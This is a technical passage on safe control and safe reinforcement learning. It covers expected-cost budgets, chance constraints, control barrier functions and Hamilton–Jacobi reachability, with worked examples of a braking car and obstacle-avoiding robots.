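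Discounting weakens the budget further. If a run again ends at the first crash, with a cost of 1, and γ = 0.99, then a crash at step 500 adds 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007 to the sum. A policy that crashes at that step in every run therefore meets a budget of 0.01. At ten steps per second, so does any policy that always crashes, as long as it crashes after the first 46 seconds. An algorithm can also lower the measured cost just by delaying the crash.

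If each run has a 1 per cent chance of ending at every step for some harmless reason, the discounted sum equals the probability that the crash happens before the run ends. But such runs last 100 steps on average, or ten seconds, and few machines operate for so short a time. With γ = 0.999, a crash that is sure to happen meets the budget only if it comes more than seven minutes into the run. However, raising γ this far also weakens the guarantee during training, since the factor 1/(1 − γ)² in CPO's bound grows a hundredfold.

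### A budget of zero

Without discounting, the expected value of this crash cost equals the probability that the machine ever crashes. A budget of zero therefore requires the machine to avoid crashing with probability one. In general, undiscounted sums can be infinite, so they need a separate theory. *Expected total cost criterion for Markov decision processes under constraints* shows that the linear programme still gives the right optimum and that randomised stationary policies still suffice, without assuming that the process ever stops.

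With d = 0, the budget is almost the same requirement as forward invariance. For the braking car, a policy meets a budget of zero from a given state only if it keeps the car in the safe set S. From p = 2 and v = −2.5, the car can no longer stop in time, so no policy meets the budget and the CMDP has no solution. The two requirements differ slightly because invariance can cover every disturbance within a bound, while a zero budget ignores disturbances whose total probability is zero.

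The usual CMDP tools, however, stop working when the cost bound is zero. No policy can have an expected cost below zero, so Slater's condition fails and the zero-gap theorem of Paternain and colleagues does not apply. No number of crash-free sampled runs can prove that the crash probability is zero. Gu and colleagues warn that a bound of zero may also lead to poor reward in practice.

In a finite problem, the designer can delete every input that might cause a crash, then every state with no inputs left, then every input that might lead to a deleted state, and repeat until nothing changes. The remaining states form the largest safe set. The designer must know which transitions are possible to do this, so the advantage of working without a model disappears once the budget is zero.

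### Budgets that hold in every run

A designer may want to allow some harm but rule out the run that costs 2,500. Sootla and colleagues do this by making the remaining budget part of the state. They add a variable z that starts at d and changes by

zₖ₊₁ = (zₖ − c(xₖ, uₖ)) / γ.

Without discounting, z is the budget minus the cost so far. The new requirement is that z stay at or above zero at all times with probability one. This is a state constraint like those of control theory, in a state space with one more dimension.

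To train such a policy, they replace the task cost by infinity whenever z is negative. An optimal policy with a finite expected task cost must then respect the budget with probability one. Since a computer cannot train on infinite costs, they use a large number n instead. For every finite n, the problem is an unconstrained Markov decision process, so any standard algorithm can work on it. As n grows, the optimal values converge to those of the problem with infinite cost. The proof assumes bounded costs, a compact set of inputs and transition probabilities that vary continuously with the state and input.

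The extra variable z lets the policy take risks early in a run and act cautiously when little budget is left. When Sootla and colleagues removed z from the state in the double pendulum task, the policy could no longer track how much budget it had used, left part of it unused and performed worse. With z in the state, they could also train one policy on random budgets between 5 and 100 and choose the budget after training.

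The method protects against late failures only if safety costs are not discounted. With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01, z grows by about 1 per cent at every harmless step and exceeds 1 after 459 steps, so a crash with a cost of 1 is then within the budget. Sootla and colleagues set the discount factor for safety costs to one in their experiments.

The guarantee applies to the solution of the infinite-cost problem, which the trained policies only approximate. Sootla and colleagues describe several of these policies as safe with probability one because none of the test runs exceeded the budget. They evaluated five training seeds on 100 runs each. Even if all 500 runs had come from a single policy, the absence of violations would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 0.6 per cent of runs exceed the budget. In a more complex navigation task, a few runs did exceed it. Raising n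 from 200 to 10,000 or more produced additional outliers, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems. The method also does nothing to prevent violations during training. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) applies an enlarged state to long-run averages.

Other methods replace the overall budget with a constraint at each step, without tracking the actual cost. Brunke and colleagues describe one that learns a "backward value function", an estimate of the cost accumulated on the way to the current state. At every step, the algorithm adds this estimate to the expected future cost and checks the sum against the budget. Another method uses Lyapunov functions to turn the budget into a condition on each state, but it needs an initial policy that already meets the budget.

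### Chance constraints, per step and per run

A chance constraint requires a rule to hold with at least a stated probability, and its strength depends on whether that probability applies to each step or to a whole run. Brunke and colleagues define it for each step separately. For example, a car might have to stay in its lane with a probability of at least 0.99 at every step. If the probability is exactly 0.99 and the steps are independent, the probability of staying in the lane for 300 steps, or half a minute at ten steps a second, is 0.99³⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent.

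In practice, steps are rarely independent. If the car leaves its lane only when it carries an unusually heavy load, which happens on 1 per cent of trips, it may be out of the lane at every step of those trips and never on other trips. The probability of staying in the lane is then 0.99 both for each step and for the whole trip. At the other extreme, the car might leave its lane exactly once on every trip, at a random moment among the 300 steps. The per-step probability is then above 0.996, but the probability of staying in the lane for a whole trip is zero.

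A joint chance constraint avoids this ambiguity by requiring the rule to hold for the entire run with probability 0.99. It is harder to compute with because it depends on how violations at different steps are related. Designers can replace it with stricter per-step constraints. The probability of at least one violation is never larger than the sum of the probabilities at each step, so a limit of 0.01/300, or about 1 in 30,000, at each step is enough. The limit would be almost the same if violations at different steps were independent. For an hour of driving, it falls to about 1 in 3.6 million, and estimating such small probabilities requires either a lot of data or a trusted model of the noise.

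Chance constraints also ignore the size of a violation. A car that strays by a centimetre counts the same as one that ends up in the oncoming lane. Some researchers therefore limit the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst runs, such as the worst 1 per cent. For the two policies with a mean cost of 25, this average is 25 for the first and 2,500 for the second. Sootla and colleagues tried a constraint of this type as a substitute for a budget that holds in every run. The constraint failed on one task and left a significant number of runs over the limit on others.

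### Slack penalties

The two terms of the soft-constraint penalty λ₁ε + λ₂ε² from the previous section have different effects. Suppose the task cost is (u − 2)², so the controller would like u = 2, but the rule is u ≤ 1. With a quadratic penalty λ₂ε², the best choice is

u = 1 + 1/(1 + λ₂).

This is 1.1 for λ₂ = 9 and 1.01 for λ₂ = 99, but it never reaches 1. The penalty needs its linear term because a quadratic penalty alone is so flat near the limit that a tiny violation is always worthwhile. With a linear penalty λ₁ε, the best choice is exactly 1 as soon as λ₁ is at least 2. That threshold is the Lagrange multiplier of the hard constraint, since the task cost falls at a rate of 2 per unit of u at the limit.

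The designer needs to know the multiplier, or an upper bound on it, to choose λ₁ safely, and the multiplier generally differs from state to state. If λ₁ is too small, the controller breaks the rule by an unspecified amount.

### The three levels and the case against them

Brunke and colleagues arrange these requirements in three levels of safety:

- Level III: the system satisfies hard constraints at every step of the task.
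- Level II: the system satisfies each constraint with at least a stated probability at each step.
- Level I: the system is only encouraged to satisfy its constraints, for example by a slack penalty.

The survey places expected-cost budgets at level I, along with most of the reinforcement learning methods it covers. Methods that learn part of a known model or certify a learned policy typically reach level II or III. Schoellig and colleagues follow a similar convention and list "CMDP soft constraints" among the possible guarantees of reinforcement learning with a learned model.

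The budget ranks low partly because the survey's formula for it adds up the same function that a hard constraint keeps at or below zero. This function is negative when the constraint is met with a margin, so safe steps can offset violations. For example, nine steps at −1 and one step at +9 add up to zero, so the run meets a budget of zero despite a large violation. Nonnegative costs, such as those in *Sauté RL*, don't have this defect.

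Even with non-negative costs, a budget differs in kind from a slack penalty, because it rules out every policy whose expected cost exceeds the limit d, while a slack penalty alone rules out none. Proving that the expected cost is at most d establishes a property of the machine, just as proving invariance does. The ranking can also place a looser requirement above a stricter one. The table below gives the largest share of 300-step runs that may contain a violation. The budgets assign a cost of 1 to the first violation in a run and 0 to any later ones.

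| Requirement | Level in the survey | Runs that may contain a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | III | none |
| Probability of 0.99 at each step | II | about 95 per cent if steps are independent, up to all otherwise |
| Budget of 0.01, no discounting | I | 1 per cent |
| Budget of 0.01, γ = 0.99 | I | about 20 per cent, if violations come at the last step |
| Slack penalty | I | no limit |

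The undiscounted budget in the third row is the same requirement as a joint chance constraint of 0.99.

The ranking is easier to defend as a description of what the methods achieved. CPO's practical version only approximates its budget, primal-dual methods can exceed their budgets during training, and Brunke and colleagues note that much of the work on CMDPs "remains confined to rather naive simulated tasks". "Level I" is therefore usually a fair judgement on these algorithms, but the mathematics of the constraint does not justify the ranking.

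The levels also fit some harms better than others. A collision is a single event, so it makes sense to forbid it at every step. Noise, radiation and wear do damage as they accumulate, even though no single step breaks a rule. A limit on each step would either stop the machine from working or fail to control the total, so a budget is the natural requirement for such harms. Whether the budget should hold on average or in every run depends on who bears the harm. If a company operates 10,000 delivery trips and cares about their combined emissions, the budget can hold on average. Even if 1 per cent of trips emit 2,500 units and the rest none, the total will usually be within about 10 per cent of 250,000 units. With radiation, each worker's own dose matters, and a low average does not protect a worker who receives a hundred times as much. The budget then has to hold in every run, with the accumulated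 dose as part of the state.

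## Control barrier functions

A budget that must hold in every run is a constraint on the state, so the designer again needs a policy that keeps the state inside a safe set. Nagumo's condition restricts the input only on the boundary of that set. A car could satisfy it by driving towards the wall at full throttle until the last moment and then braking as hard as it can. A control barrier function extends the restriction to the whole set and tightens it gradually as the state approaches the boundary.

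### Definition and origins

Let the dynamics be control-affine, ẋ = f₀(x) + g(x)u, with u from a set U of allowed inputs. Let h be a continuously differentiable function of the state, and let S be the set where h(x) ≥ 0. By the chain rule, h changes at the rate

ḣ = ∇h(x)·f₀(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x) u.

Control texts write L_f h and L_g h for the two products and call them Lie derivatives. L_f h is the rate of change of h at zero input, and L_g h is what each unit of input adds to that rate. The function h is a control barrier function if

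sup { L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u : u ∈ U } ≥ −α(h(x))

for every x in a region D that contains S. The left side is the highest rate of change of h that the allowed inputs can achieve. The function α must be of extended class K∞, which means that it is strictly increasing, zero at zero and unbounded in both directions. The usual choice is α(h) = γh with a constant γ > 0. If γ is 2 per second, h may fall at a rate of up to 2 where h = 1 and up to 0.2 where h = 0.1, but it may not fall at all on the boundary.

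The term α(h) was a late addition, according to *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019). In the 2000s Stephen Prajna and colleagues introduced barrier certificates, which prove that a system without a free input never reaches an unsafe set. They took the word "barrier" from optimisation, where a barrier function is a penalty that keeps the solution away from forbidden regions. In the notation used here, their condition was ḣ ≥ 0. Wieland and Allgöwer extended the idea to systems with inputs in 2007, requiring that some input make ḣ ≥ 0. This condition is stricter than necessary. If h is a car's distance to a wall, the car could never move closer, even from 100 metres away.

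Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada relaxed the condition in 2014. They used a function such as B = 1/h, which grows without limit at the boundary, and allowed B to rise quickly far from the boundary but only slowly near it. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) added a version that uses h directly. The values of h stay finite, which suits small onboard computers, and h is also defined outside the safe set.

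### Why the set is invariant

Suppose a policy always picks an input that satisfies the inequality with α(h) = γh. Then ḣ ≥ −γh along every trajectory, and therefore

d/dt [exp(γt) h] = exp(γt)(ḣ + γh) ≥ 0.

The product exp(γt)h never falls below its starting value, so

h(x(t)) ≥ exp(−γt) h(x(0)).

If the state starts in S, the right side is never negative, so the state stays in S. For other choices of α, the comparison lemma gives the same result by comparing h with the solution of ẏ = −α(y) that starts at the same value.

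This proof assumes that the inequality also holds just outside S. Often it holds only on S, because no input can move a state outside S back toward it. The general theorem, as Ames and colleagues state it in 2019, also requires that the gradient ∇h be nonzero everywhere on the boundary and that the policy be Lipschitz continuous. Any such policy that satisfies the inequality then makes S forward invariant.

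An artificial example shows why the gradient condition matters. A point moves to the right at constant speed, ẋ = 1, and h = −x³, so S is the set x ≤ 0. Inside S, ḣ = −3x², which equals −α(h) for α(h) = 3h^(2/3). The inequality therefore holds everywhere in S, yet the point crosses the boundary. The gradient of h is zero at x = 0, so ḣ is zero there whichever way the point moves. Ames and colleagues note that the 2016 paper had left the gradient condition unstated. The Lipschitz condition rules out systems such as the earlier ẋ = √|x|, where several trajectories can start from the same state.

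If the inequality holds outside S, where h is negative, then −α(h) is positive and h must rise. A gust or a model error may push the state out of S, but the policy then drives it back. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, study the extent to which invariance holds under such perturbations of the dynamics.

The 2019 survey also gives a converse. If S is closed and bounded, ∇h is non-zero on its boundary and some policy keeps S forward invariant, then h satisfies the inequality on S for some α. The converse can fail if S is unbounded. In a counterexample from the 2016 paper, ḣ = x₁h + 1, where x₁ is one of the state variables. On the boundary ḣ is 1, so S is forward invariant. But at any fixed h > 0, x₁ can be arbitrarily negative, so h can fall arbitrarily fast and no α(h) bounds the rate.

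### In discrete time

For a digital controller with xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), the corresponding condition is that some allowed input gives

h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ) h(xₖ), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

By induction, h(xₖ) ≥ (1 − γ)ᵏ h(x₀), which is never negative if the system starts in S. The proof does not require gradients or continuity, but it covers only the sampling instants. With γ = 1, the condition reduces to h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ 0, the one-step test for control invariance.

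In the earlier sampling example, the braking car was at p = 2.05 and v = −2, with a tenth of a second between commands. With h = p − v²/2, the next value of h is

h = −0.15 + 0.205u − 0.005u².

The car must brake with u of at least 0.75 for γ = 1 and at least 0.87 for γ = 0.5. The square of u appears because the next state depends on u and h is a nonlinear function of that state. The continuous-time condition, by contrast, is linear in u for every control-affine system.

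### The smallest change to an input

A barrier function restricts the input but does not choose it. Usually another policy, designed for the task, proposes an input u_des, and a safety filter replaces it with the nearest input that satisfies the inequality:

minimise ½|u − u_des|²

subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

This is a quadratic programme, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. With only one constraint and no input limits, it has a closed-form solution. Let a be L_g h written as a column vector, and let

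s = L_f h + L_g h u_des + α(h)

be the amount by which u_des satisfies the inequality. If s ≥ 0, the filter leaves u_des unchanged. If s < 0, setting the derivative of the Lagrangian ½|u − u_des|² − λ(a·(u − u_des) + s) to zero gives u = u_des + λa. The constraint then holds with equality, so λ|a|² = −s and

u = u_des − (s/|a|²) a.

Suppose a robot moves on a floor and its input is its velocity, ẋ = u. A round pillar of radius 1 stands at the origin, so h = x₁² + x₂² − 1. At x = (−1.5, 0.5) the gradient is (−3, 1) and h = 1.5. The task policy proposes u_des = (2, 0), which would reduce h at a rate of 6. With γ = 1, h may fall at a rate of only 1.5, so s = −4.5. Since |a|² = 10, the filter adds 0.45 × (−3, 1) and outputs

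u = (0.65, 0.45).

The robot slows from 2 to about 0.8 and turns away from the pillar. With γ = 4, h is allowed to fall at a rate of up to 6, so the filter changes nothing.

Input limits add more linear constraints, and the computer then has to solve the programme numerically. This is fast enough for real machines. Ames and colleagues report in the 2016 paper that related quadratic programmes ran 200 to 1,000 times a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars. However, their proof that the resulting policy is Lipschitz continuous does not cover the programme with input limits, so the theorem's second condition needs a separate check.

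### Relative degree and the braking car

The braking car has dp/dt = v, dv/dt = u and |u| ≤ 1, with the wall at p = 0. The obvious candidate for the barrier function is the distance to the wall, h = p. Its rate of change is v, which does not contain u. L_g h is therefore zero, and the inequality reduces to v ≥ −α(p), so the driver's input at that moment cannot affect whether it holds. The input appears only in the second derivative of h, so h has relative degree two. The same is true of any position constraint on a machine driven by forces.

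High-order barrier functions treat v ≥ −γ₁p as a constraint in its own right. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, set out the construction for any relative degree. For the car it begins with

φ₁ = p, φ₂ = φ̇₁ + γ₁φ₁ = v + γ₁p,

and requires φ̇₂ + γ₂φ₂ ≥ 0. The comparison proof then shows that φ₂ stays non-negative and, applied again, that p does too, as long as both are non-negative at the start. If the input appeared only in the fifth derivative, the designer would need five such stages. In the 2019 survey, Ames and colleagues use this method for a walking robot on stepping stones. Barriers keep the swinging foot inside one circle and outside another, so that it lands on the next stone.

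With γ₁ = γ₂ = 1, the car's condition is

u ≥ −2v − p.

At p = 1.5 and v = −1.5 this requires u ≥ 1.5, but the brakes deliver at most 1, so the filter has no solution. Yet the car needs only 1.125 metres to stop and would come to rest 37.5 centimetres from the wall. Changing γ₂ does not help because φ₂ is zero at this state. The set v + p ≥ 0 also excludes some states from which the car could stop. At p = 0.5 and v = −0.9, for example, the car needs about 0.4 metres to stop, but v + p is negative.

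A lower γ₁ and a speed limit together make the construction valid. On the boundary v = −γ₁p, the condition requires u ≥ γ₁|v|, which is always feasible if γ₁ times the top speed is at most 1. For a top speed of 2 metres per second, γ₁ can be 0.5. The car may then travel at top speed only if it is at least 4 metres from the wall, twice its stopping distance.

The linear term γ₁p is what wastes this space, since the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. The designer can replace it with √(2p), which is also increasing and zero at zero. This gives the braking-distance barrier

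φ₂ = v + √(2p), with φ̇₂ = u + v/√(2p) for p > 0.

The conditions p ≥ 0 and φ₂ ≥ 0 together define the car's largest safe set. In this set, v/√(2p) ≥ −1, so full braking makes φ̇₂ non-negative and the inequality is feasible for every α. At p = 1.5 and v = −1.5, with α(φ₂) = φ₂, the filter requires only u ≥ 0.63.

This function is not differentiable at p = 0, where the slope of √(2p) is infinite, so the theorem does not apply at the wall. The difficulty also affects the policy. If the driver proposes u = 0, the filter's output tends to 1 as the car follows the boundary of the safe set to a stop at the wall, but it is 0 for a stationary car however close it stands. The policy is therefore discontinuous at the parked state. A small constant δ > 0 removes the problem:

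φ₂ = v + √(2p + δ²) − δ.

This version is smooth at the wall and still feasible with |u| ≤ 1, but it makes the safe set slightly smaller. With δ = 0.1, the highest permitted speed at 2 metres falls from 2 to 1.90.

Input limits can also invalidate a barrier of relative degree one. In the 2016 paper, Ames and colleagues design a cruise control that keeps a car at least 1.8 seconds behind the one in front, using h = D − 1.8v, where D is the gap and v the car's own speed. The input appears in ḣ, so h is a valid barrier if braking is unlimited. But a car at the minimum gap, driving at 22 metres per second behind a car travelling at a steady 10, would have to brake at 12/1.8 ≈ 6.7 metres per second squared. The simulated car kept its distance but exceeded the limits for a comfortable ride. Ames and colleagues then derived new barriers that account for the available braking force.

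### Candidates and valid barriers

Kim argues that much work on robots uses candidate barrier functions without checking that they are valid. A candidate barrier function is any continuously differentiable function whose non-negative set lies inside the constraint set, such as the distance to an obstacle. It is valid only if, at every state in the claimed safe set, some input within the machine's real limits satisfies the inequality. Where no such input exists, the quadratic programme has no solution and the theorem does not apply. A paper that assumes its h is a control barrier function therefore assumes that safe inputs exist, which is a less obvious form of the circular argument described in the section on safe sets.

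Kim's objection to experiments on velocity-controlled robots applies here too. Such a robot is "passively safe", meaning the set stays forward invariant at zero input. A sufficient condition is L_f h ≥ 0 throughout the set. The experiment then succeeds even with an unchecked candidate, such as the squared distance to an obstacle minus a constant.

Teaching examples can have the same limitation. UW CTRL's *Control certificate functions*, an online course text, works through an oscillator with ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + u and h = 1 − x₁² − x₂². Here ḣ = −2x₂u, so zero input keeps h constant and the barrier is valid for every α. (The course rearranges the condition to u ≤ γh/(2x₂), which is correct only for positive x₂; for negative x₂ the inequality reverses.) The exercise gives students practice with the calculation but does not show them a case where the available input is too weak to satisfy the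 barrier condition.

Kim tested this in simulation on three systems: a point robot controlled by velocity, a point robot controlled by acceleration, and a three-joint planar arm controlled by joint speeds. Each had to reach a goal in a 10-by-10-metre area with ten round obstacles, in 100 random trials per setting. Kim compared a controller that used a barrier constraint with one that used a naive constraint, which only required the predicted position one step ahead (two for the acceleration-controlled robot) to be free of collisions.

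The velocity-controlled robot and the arm never collided with either constraint. The acceleration-controlled robot, whose acceleration could not exceed 5 metres per second squared, collided in 87 to 93 per cent of trials with the naive constraint. With a high-order barrier, the collision rate depended on the gains γ₁ = γ₂ and on the speed limit:

| γ₁ = γ₂ | 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s | 4 m/s | 5 m/s |
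|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 31% | 33% | 32% | 30% |
| 4 | 17% | 68% | 68% | 63% | 60% |
| 5 | 50% | 80% | 82% | 77% | 74% |

The quadratic programme had no solution in up to 8 per cent of trials. The collisions prove that the high-gain barriers were invalid for this robot. Kim acknowledges that the other barriers could also be invalid, even though they produced no collisions. In front of a straight wall, gains of 2 and a speed of 5 could require a deceleration of 2 × 5 = 10, twice the limit.

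The critique is logically sound, because a theorem guarantees nothing when its hypothesis fails. Kim does not count the papers that make the mistake, so the tutorial does not establish how common it is. Others had seen the gap earlier. Cohen, Molnar and Ames write in *Safety-critical control for autonomous systems* (2024) that the field has many types of barrier function but few methods for constructing one. In 2016, Ames and colleagues called the design of barriers with high relative degree and limited inputs an open question, although they solved it by hand for their two automotive examples.

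### Constructing a valid barrier

Input-constrained barrier functions, which Agrawal and Panagou introduced in 2021, modify the high-order construction. At each stage, the designer assumes the worst allowed input and adds another condition on the state. The process ends when some allowed input satisfies the last inequality throughout the remaining set. The designer must still choose suitable functions α. For the braking car, √(2p) works without a speed limit, while γ₁p requires one.

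Another method starts from a fallback policy β, such as full braking or a swerve. Let ρ be a function that is non-negative exactly on the constraint set. Ames and colleagues define h(x) in the 2019 survey as the lowest value that ρ would ever reach if the machine switched to β in state x. For the car, with ρ = p and β = 1, this is

h = p − v²/2 if v < 0, and h = p otherwise.

The gradient is continuous and never zero, and u = 1 gives ḣ ≥ 0, so h is valid on its whole safe set. The general theorem requires smooth dynamics under β and a unique state at which ρ is lowest. The input β(x) then satisfies the inequality everywhere in the safe set. In the 2016 paper, a lane-keeping system uses a barrier of this form. The barrier compares the car's distance from the lane's edge with the distance it needs to stop its sideways motion.

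The fallback policy does not have to be safe from every state, but a poor one, such as half braking, gives a small safe set. For most machines there is no formula for h, so the computer has to simulate the fallback at every step and estimate the gradient of the result. This takes a lot of computation when there are many state variables.

Sum-of-squares programming moves the computation to the design stage. A polynomial such as x² − 2x + 2 = (x − 1)² + 1 is never negative because it is a sum of squares, and a computer can search for such decompositions by convex optimisation. Suppose f₀, g, ρ and the fallback policy β are all polynomials. The computer then looks for a polynomial h, positive numbers a and ε, and sums of squares s₁ and s₂ such that both

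−h − ε + s₁ρ and L_f h + L_g h β + ah − s₂h

are sums of squares. Wherever ρ is negative, the condition on −h − ε + s₁ρ forces h to be negative, so the safe set lies inside the constraint set. Wherever h is non-negative, the other condition gives L_f h + L_g h β ≥ −ah, which is the barrier inequality for an input that the machine can actually apply.

The products ah and s₂h make the problem non-convex because both factors in each product are unknown. Algorithms therefore fix h while they search for a and s₂, then fix those and improve h. Ames and colleagues cite barriers for lane keeping and cruise control that came from this procedure. Cohen and colleagues note that the computation scales poorly with the number of state variables, so the method suits models of modest size.

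For walking robots and aircraft, Cohen and colleagues recommend designing the barrier for a simpler model and proving that the real machine follows that model closely enough. Suppose the designer treats the car's velocity as its input and uses the barrier h = p, which allows a velocity of −γp. The real car misses this velocity by e = v + γp. The policy u = −γv − ke makes the error shrink at the rate k, and if k > γ, the function

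H = p − |e|/(k − γ)

satisfies Ḣ ≥ −γH wherever it is differentiable. If H is non-negative at the start, it stays so, and the car never reaches negative p. This supplies the step that Kim finds missing between velocity-controlled models and machines with momentum. The input limit remains a separate condition, since −γv − ke may exceed what the brakes can deliver.

### Safe robots that get stuck or drift away

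A valid barrier guarantees that the state stays in S, but not that it reaches the goal. To drive the state there, many controllers also use a control Lyapunov function V, which extends the idea of a Lyapunov function to systems with inputs. Away from the goal, some input always makes V decrease. A single quadratic programme can then enforce the barrier inequality as a hard constraint and relax the decrease condition on V when the two conflict.

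Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, show that this can stop a robot far from its goal. In their example, the input is the robot's velocity, the goal is the origin, and V = 3x₁² + ½x₂². A round obstacle of radius 1.5 is centred at (0, 3). At the top of the obstacle, (0, 4.5), moving straight down would reduce V fastest, but the barrier forbids any downward motion. The programme also keeps the input small, so its solution is u = 0 and the robot stays there.

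A small sideways push does not free the robot. At this point the gradient of V is three times that of h, because 4.5/1.5 = 3. If the robot moves a small distance z sideways along the edge, the pull from V draws it back in proportion to 6z, while the curve of the obstacle lets it slide away in proportion to 3z. The pull is stronger, so the robot returns. With the rounder function V = ½x₁² + ½x₂², the pull would be only z, and the robot would slide around the obstacle. In the simulation by Reis and colleagues, even a robot that started at (4, 4) failed to reach the goal.

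They remove these equilibria by letting the programme rotate V as the robot nears the obstacle, so that the gradients of V and h no longer line up. The proof requires a convex h and an input matrix g of full rank. In simulation, the robots then reached the origin.

A filter can also make part of the state grow without limit. Choi and colleagues demonstrate this with the system

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = u, ẋ₃ = 3x₁ + x₂ + bx₃,

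where b is a constant, and the constraint x₁ ≥ 0. The barrier h = x₁ has relative degree two, and with gains of 2 and 3 the filter outputs the larger of the proposed input and −5x₂ − 6x₁. It keeps both x₁ and 2x₁ + x₂ non-negative. Their sum is 3x₁ + x₂, so the filter never lets this term push x₃ downwards. If b = 1 and x₃ starts above zero, x₃ grows at least as fast as exp(t). Without the filter, the task policy brought the whole state to rest, whereas with it x₃ diverged while x₁ stayed safely non-negative. With b = −1, x₃ decays by itself and the filtered system stayed bounded.

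Choi and colleagues derive conditions that exclude such divergence and call them minimum phase conditions, after a similar requirement in classical control. They divide the state into a part that determines h and its derivatives and an internal part, here x₃. An enforced barrier acts on the internal part like an input that can never be negative, so the designer must check that such an input can stabilise the internal part. In a linear system with one input, it can do so only if the internal part is stable on its own. A second input can help, because the designer can use it to stabilise x₃ directly.

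In nonlinear systems the gains matter as well. Choi and colleagues simulated a pole on a cart with a barrier that kept the pole within 60 degrees of upright. A policy that only just satisfied the barrier let the cart drift away. A policy designed to also stabilise the cart's position failed with gains of 2 but succeeded with gains of 10. However, the theory assumes unlimited inputs, and high gains made the braking car's condition infeasible. If the drift is harmful, the designer can add a limit on the cart's position to the constraint set. The barrier for the pole's angle is then only a candidate, because its safe set includes positions beyond that limit.

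## Hamilton–Jacobi reachability and the largest safe set

A barrier function certifies only the safe set its designer found, which may be too small to be useful. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) describes prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp because they could not find a safe merge onto a moderately busy highway. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability instead computes the largest safe set, Aubin's viability kernel, from the dynamics, input limits and constraints. It produces a function V of the state that is non-negative exactly where the machine can stay safe forever.

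### A game against the disturbance

Let l(x) be the safety margin in state x, a function that is non-negative exactly on the constraint set, such as the distance to a wall. The score of a trajectory is the smallest margin it ever reaches. The controller chooses u to make this score high and the disturbance chooses w to make it low, so the value of the game is

V(x) = inf over w, sup over u, of inf { l(x(t)) : t ≥ 0 }.

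A worst-case guarantee for the car has to cover the gusts that a malicious opponent would choose. As Yu explains, this opponent has an advantage because it may respond to the controller's present input, though it cannot anticipate later ones. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, calls this the conservative choice, because a guarantee against such an opponent also holds against a less informed one.

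The states with V < 0 form the backward reachable tube, from which the disturbance can force a violation. Some texts reverse the signs of l and V, so positive values mean danger.

For the braking car with |u| ≤ 1, take l = p. Without a disturbance, the best the driver can do is to brake fully until the car stops, and

V(p, v) = p if v ≥ 0, and p − v²/2 if v < 0.

At p = 2 and v = −2 the value is 0, so the car is barely safe. At p = 2 and v = −2.5 it is −1.125, because in the model the car can roll through the wall and stop 1.125 metres behind it. Forward invariance gave no reason to brake in the second state, since a crash was certain anyway. The policy that achieves V does brake there, because braking keeps the worst margin as high as possible.

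Now suppose a gust or a slope can change the acceleration by up to 0.2 in either direction. In the worst case it pushes towards the wall throughout, full braking slows the car at only 0.8, and the value for v < 0 becomes

V = p − v²/(2 × 0.8) = p − v²/1.6.

At p = 2 and v = −2 this is −0.5. The state that was barely safe is now unsafe, and under the worst push the car hits the wall at about 0.9 metres per second. At this speed the car must be at least 2.5 metres from the wall to count as safe, even on a day without wind.

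### A minimum instead of a sum

Unlike an expected-cost budget, V does not add up costs over time or average them over disturbances. A drive that keeps a margin of 3 metres for 99 steps but is half a metre inside the wall for one step scores −0.5, its smallest margin. In a sum of margins, the safe steps would offset the violation, as in Brunke and colleagues' formula for a budget.

The treatment of chance also differs. If the full push of 0.2 occurs in one drive in a thousand, a policy that crashes only in that drive meets a budget of 0.01 crashes per drive, but V is −0.5 however rare the push is. Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner, but warn that for cars a probabilistic assessment may miss rare, extreme events.

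### The variational inequality

Solving the game for every possible input signal would be hopeless. Dynamic programming replaces it with a condition at each state. Let

H(x) = max over u, min over w, of ∇V(x)·f(x, u, w)

be the rate at which V changes when both sides play their best. Then V satisfies

min { H(x), l(x) − V(x) } = 0.

The minimum of two numbers is zero if neither is negative and at least one is zero. The term l − V cannot be negative because V is the worst margin over all time, including the present, and so cannot exceed the present margin l. H cannot be negative because the controller can always stop V from falling. If the worst moment is now, V equals l and the first term is zero. If it is still to come, V stays constant under the best control until then, so H is zero.

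Both cases occur for the braking car without a disturbance. While the car approaches the wall, ∇V = (1, −v), so H = v + |v| = 0, and l − V equals the braking distance, v²/2. When it drives away, V = p, so l − V = 0 and H = v > 0.

In general V has kinks where its gradient does not exist, and mathematicians use a weaker notion of solution, the viscosity solution, to make sense of the equation there. The equation also has useless solutions. Any constant below every value of l satisfies it, since its gradient is zero. Computers therefore solve a version with a finite horizon T,

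min { ∂V/∂t + H, l − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x),

and work backwards from T until V stops changing. Derajić describes one backward step on a grid of states. The solver adds H times the step length to V at every grid point, using differences between neighbouring points for the gradient, and then lowers any value that exceeds l. At p = 1 and v = −2, V starts at 1, drops to about 0.8 after a tenth of a second, and settles at −1 after two seconds, the time that the car needs to stop.

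### The cost of a grid

With 100 points per state variable, the braking car needs a grid of 10,000 cells. Six state variables need 100⁶ = 10¹² cells, which take up 4 terabytes at 4 bytes each. A computer that updates a hundred million cells a second would need almost three hours for one backward step. A standard model of a drone has twelve state variables and would need 10²⁴ cells. Yu puts the practical limit of grid methods at four or five state variables, and Derajić at five or six.

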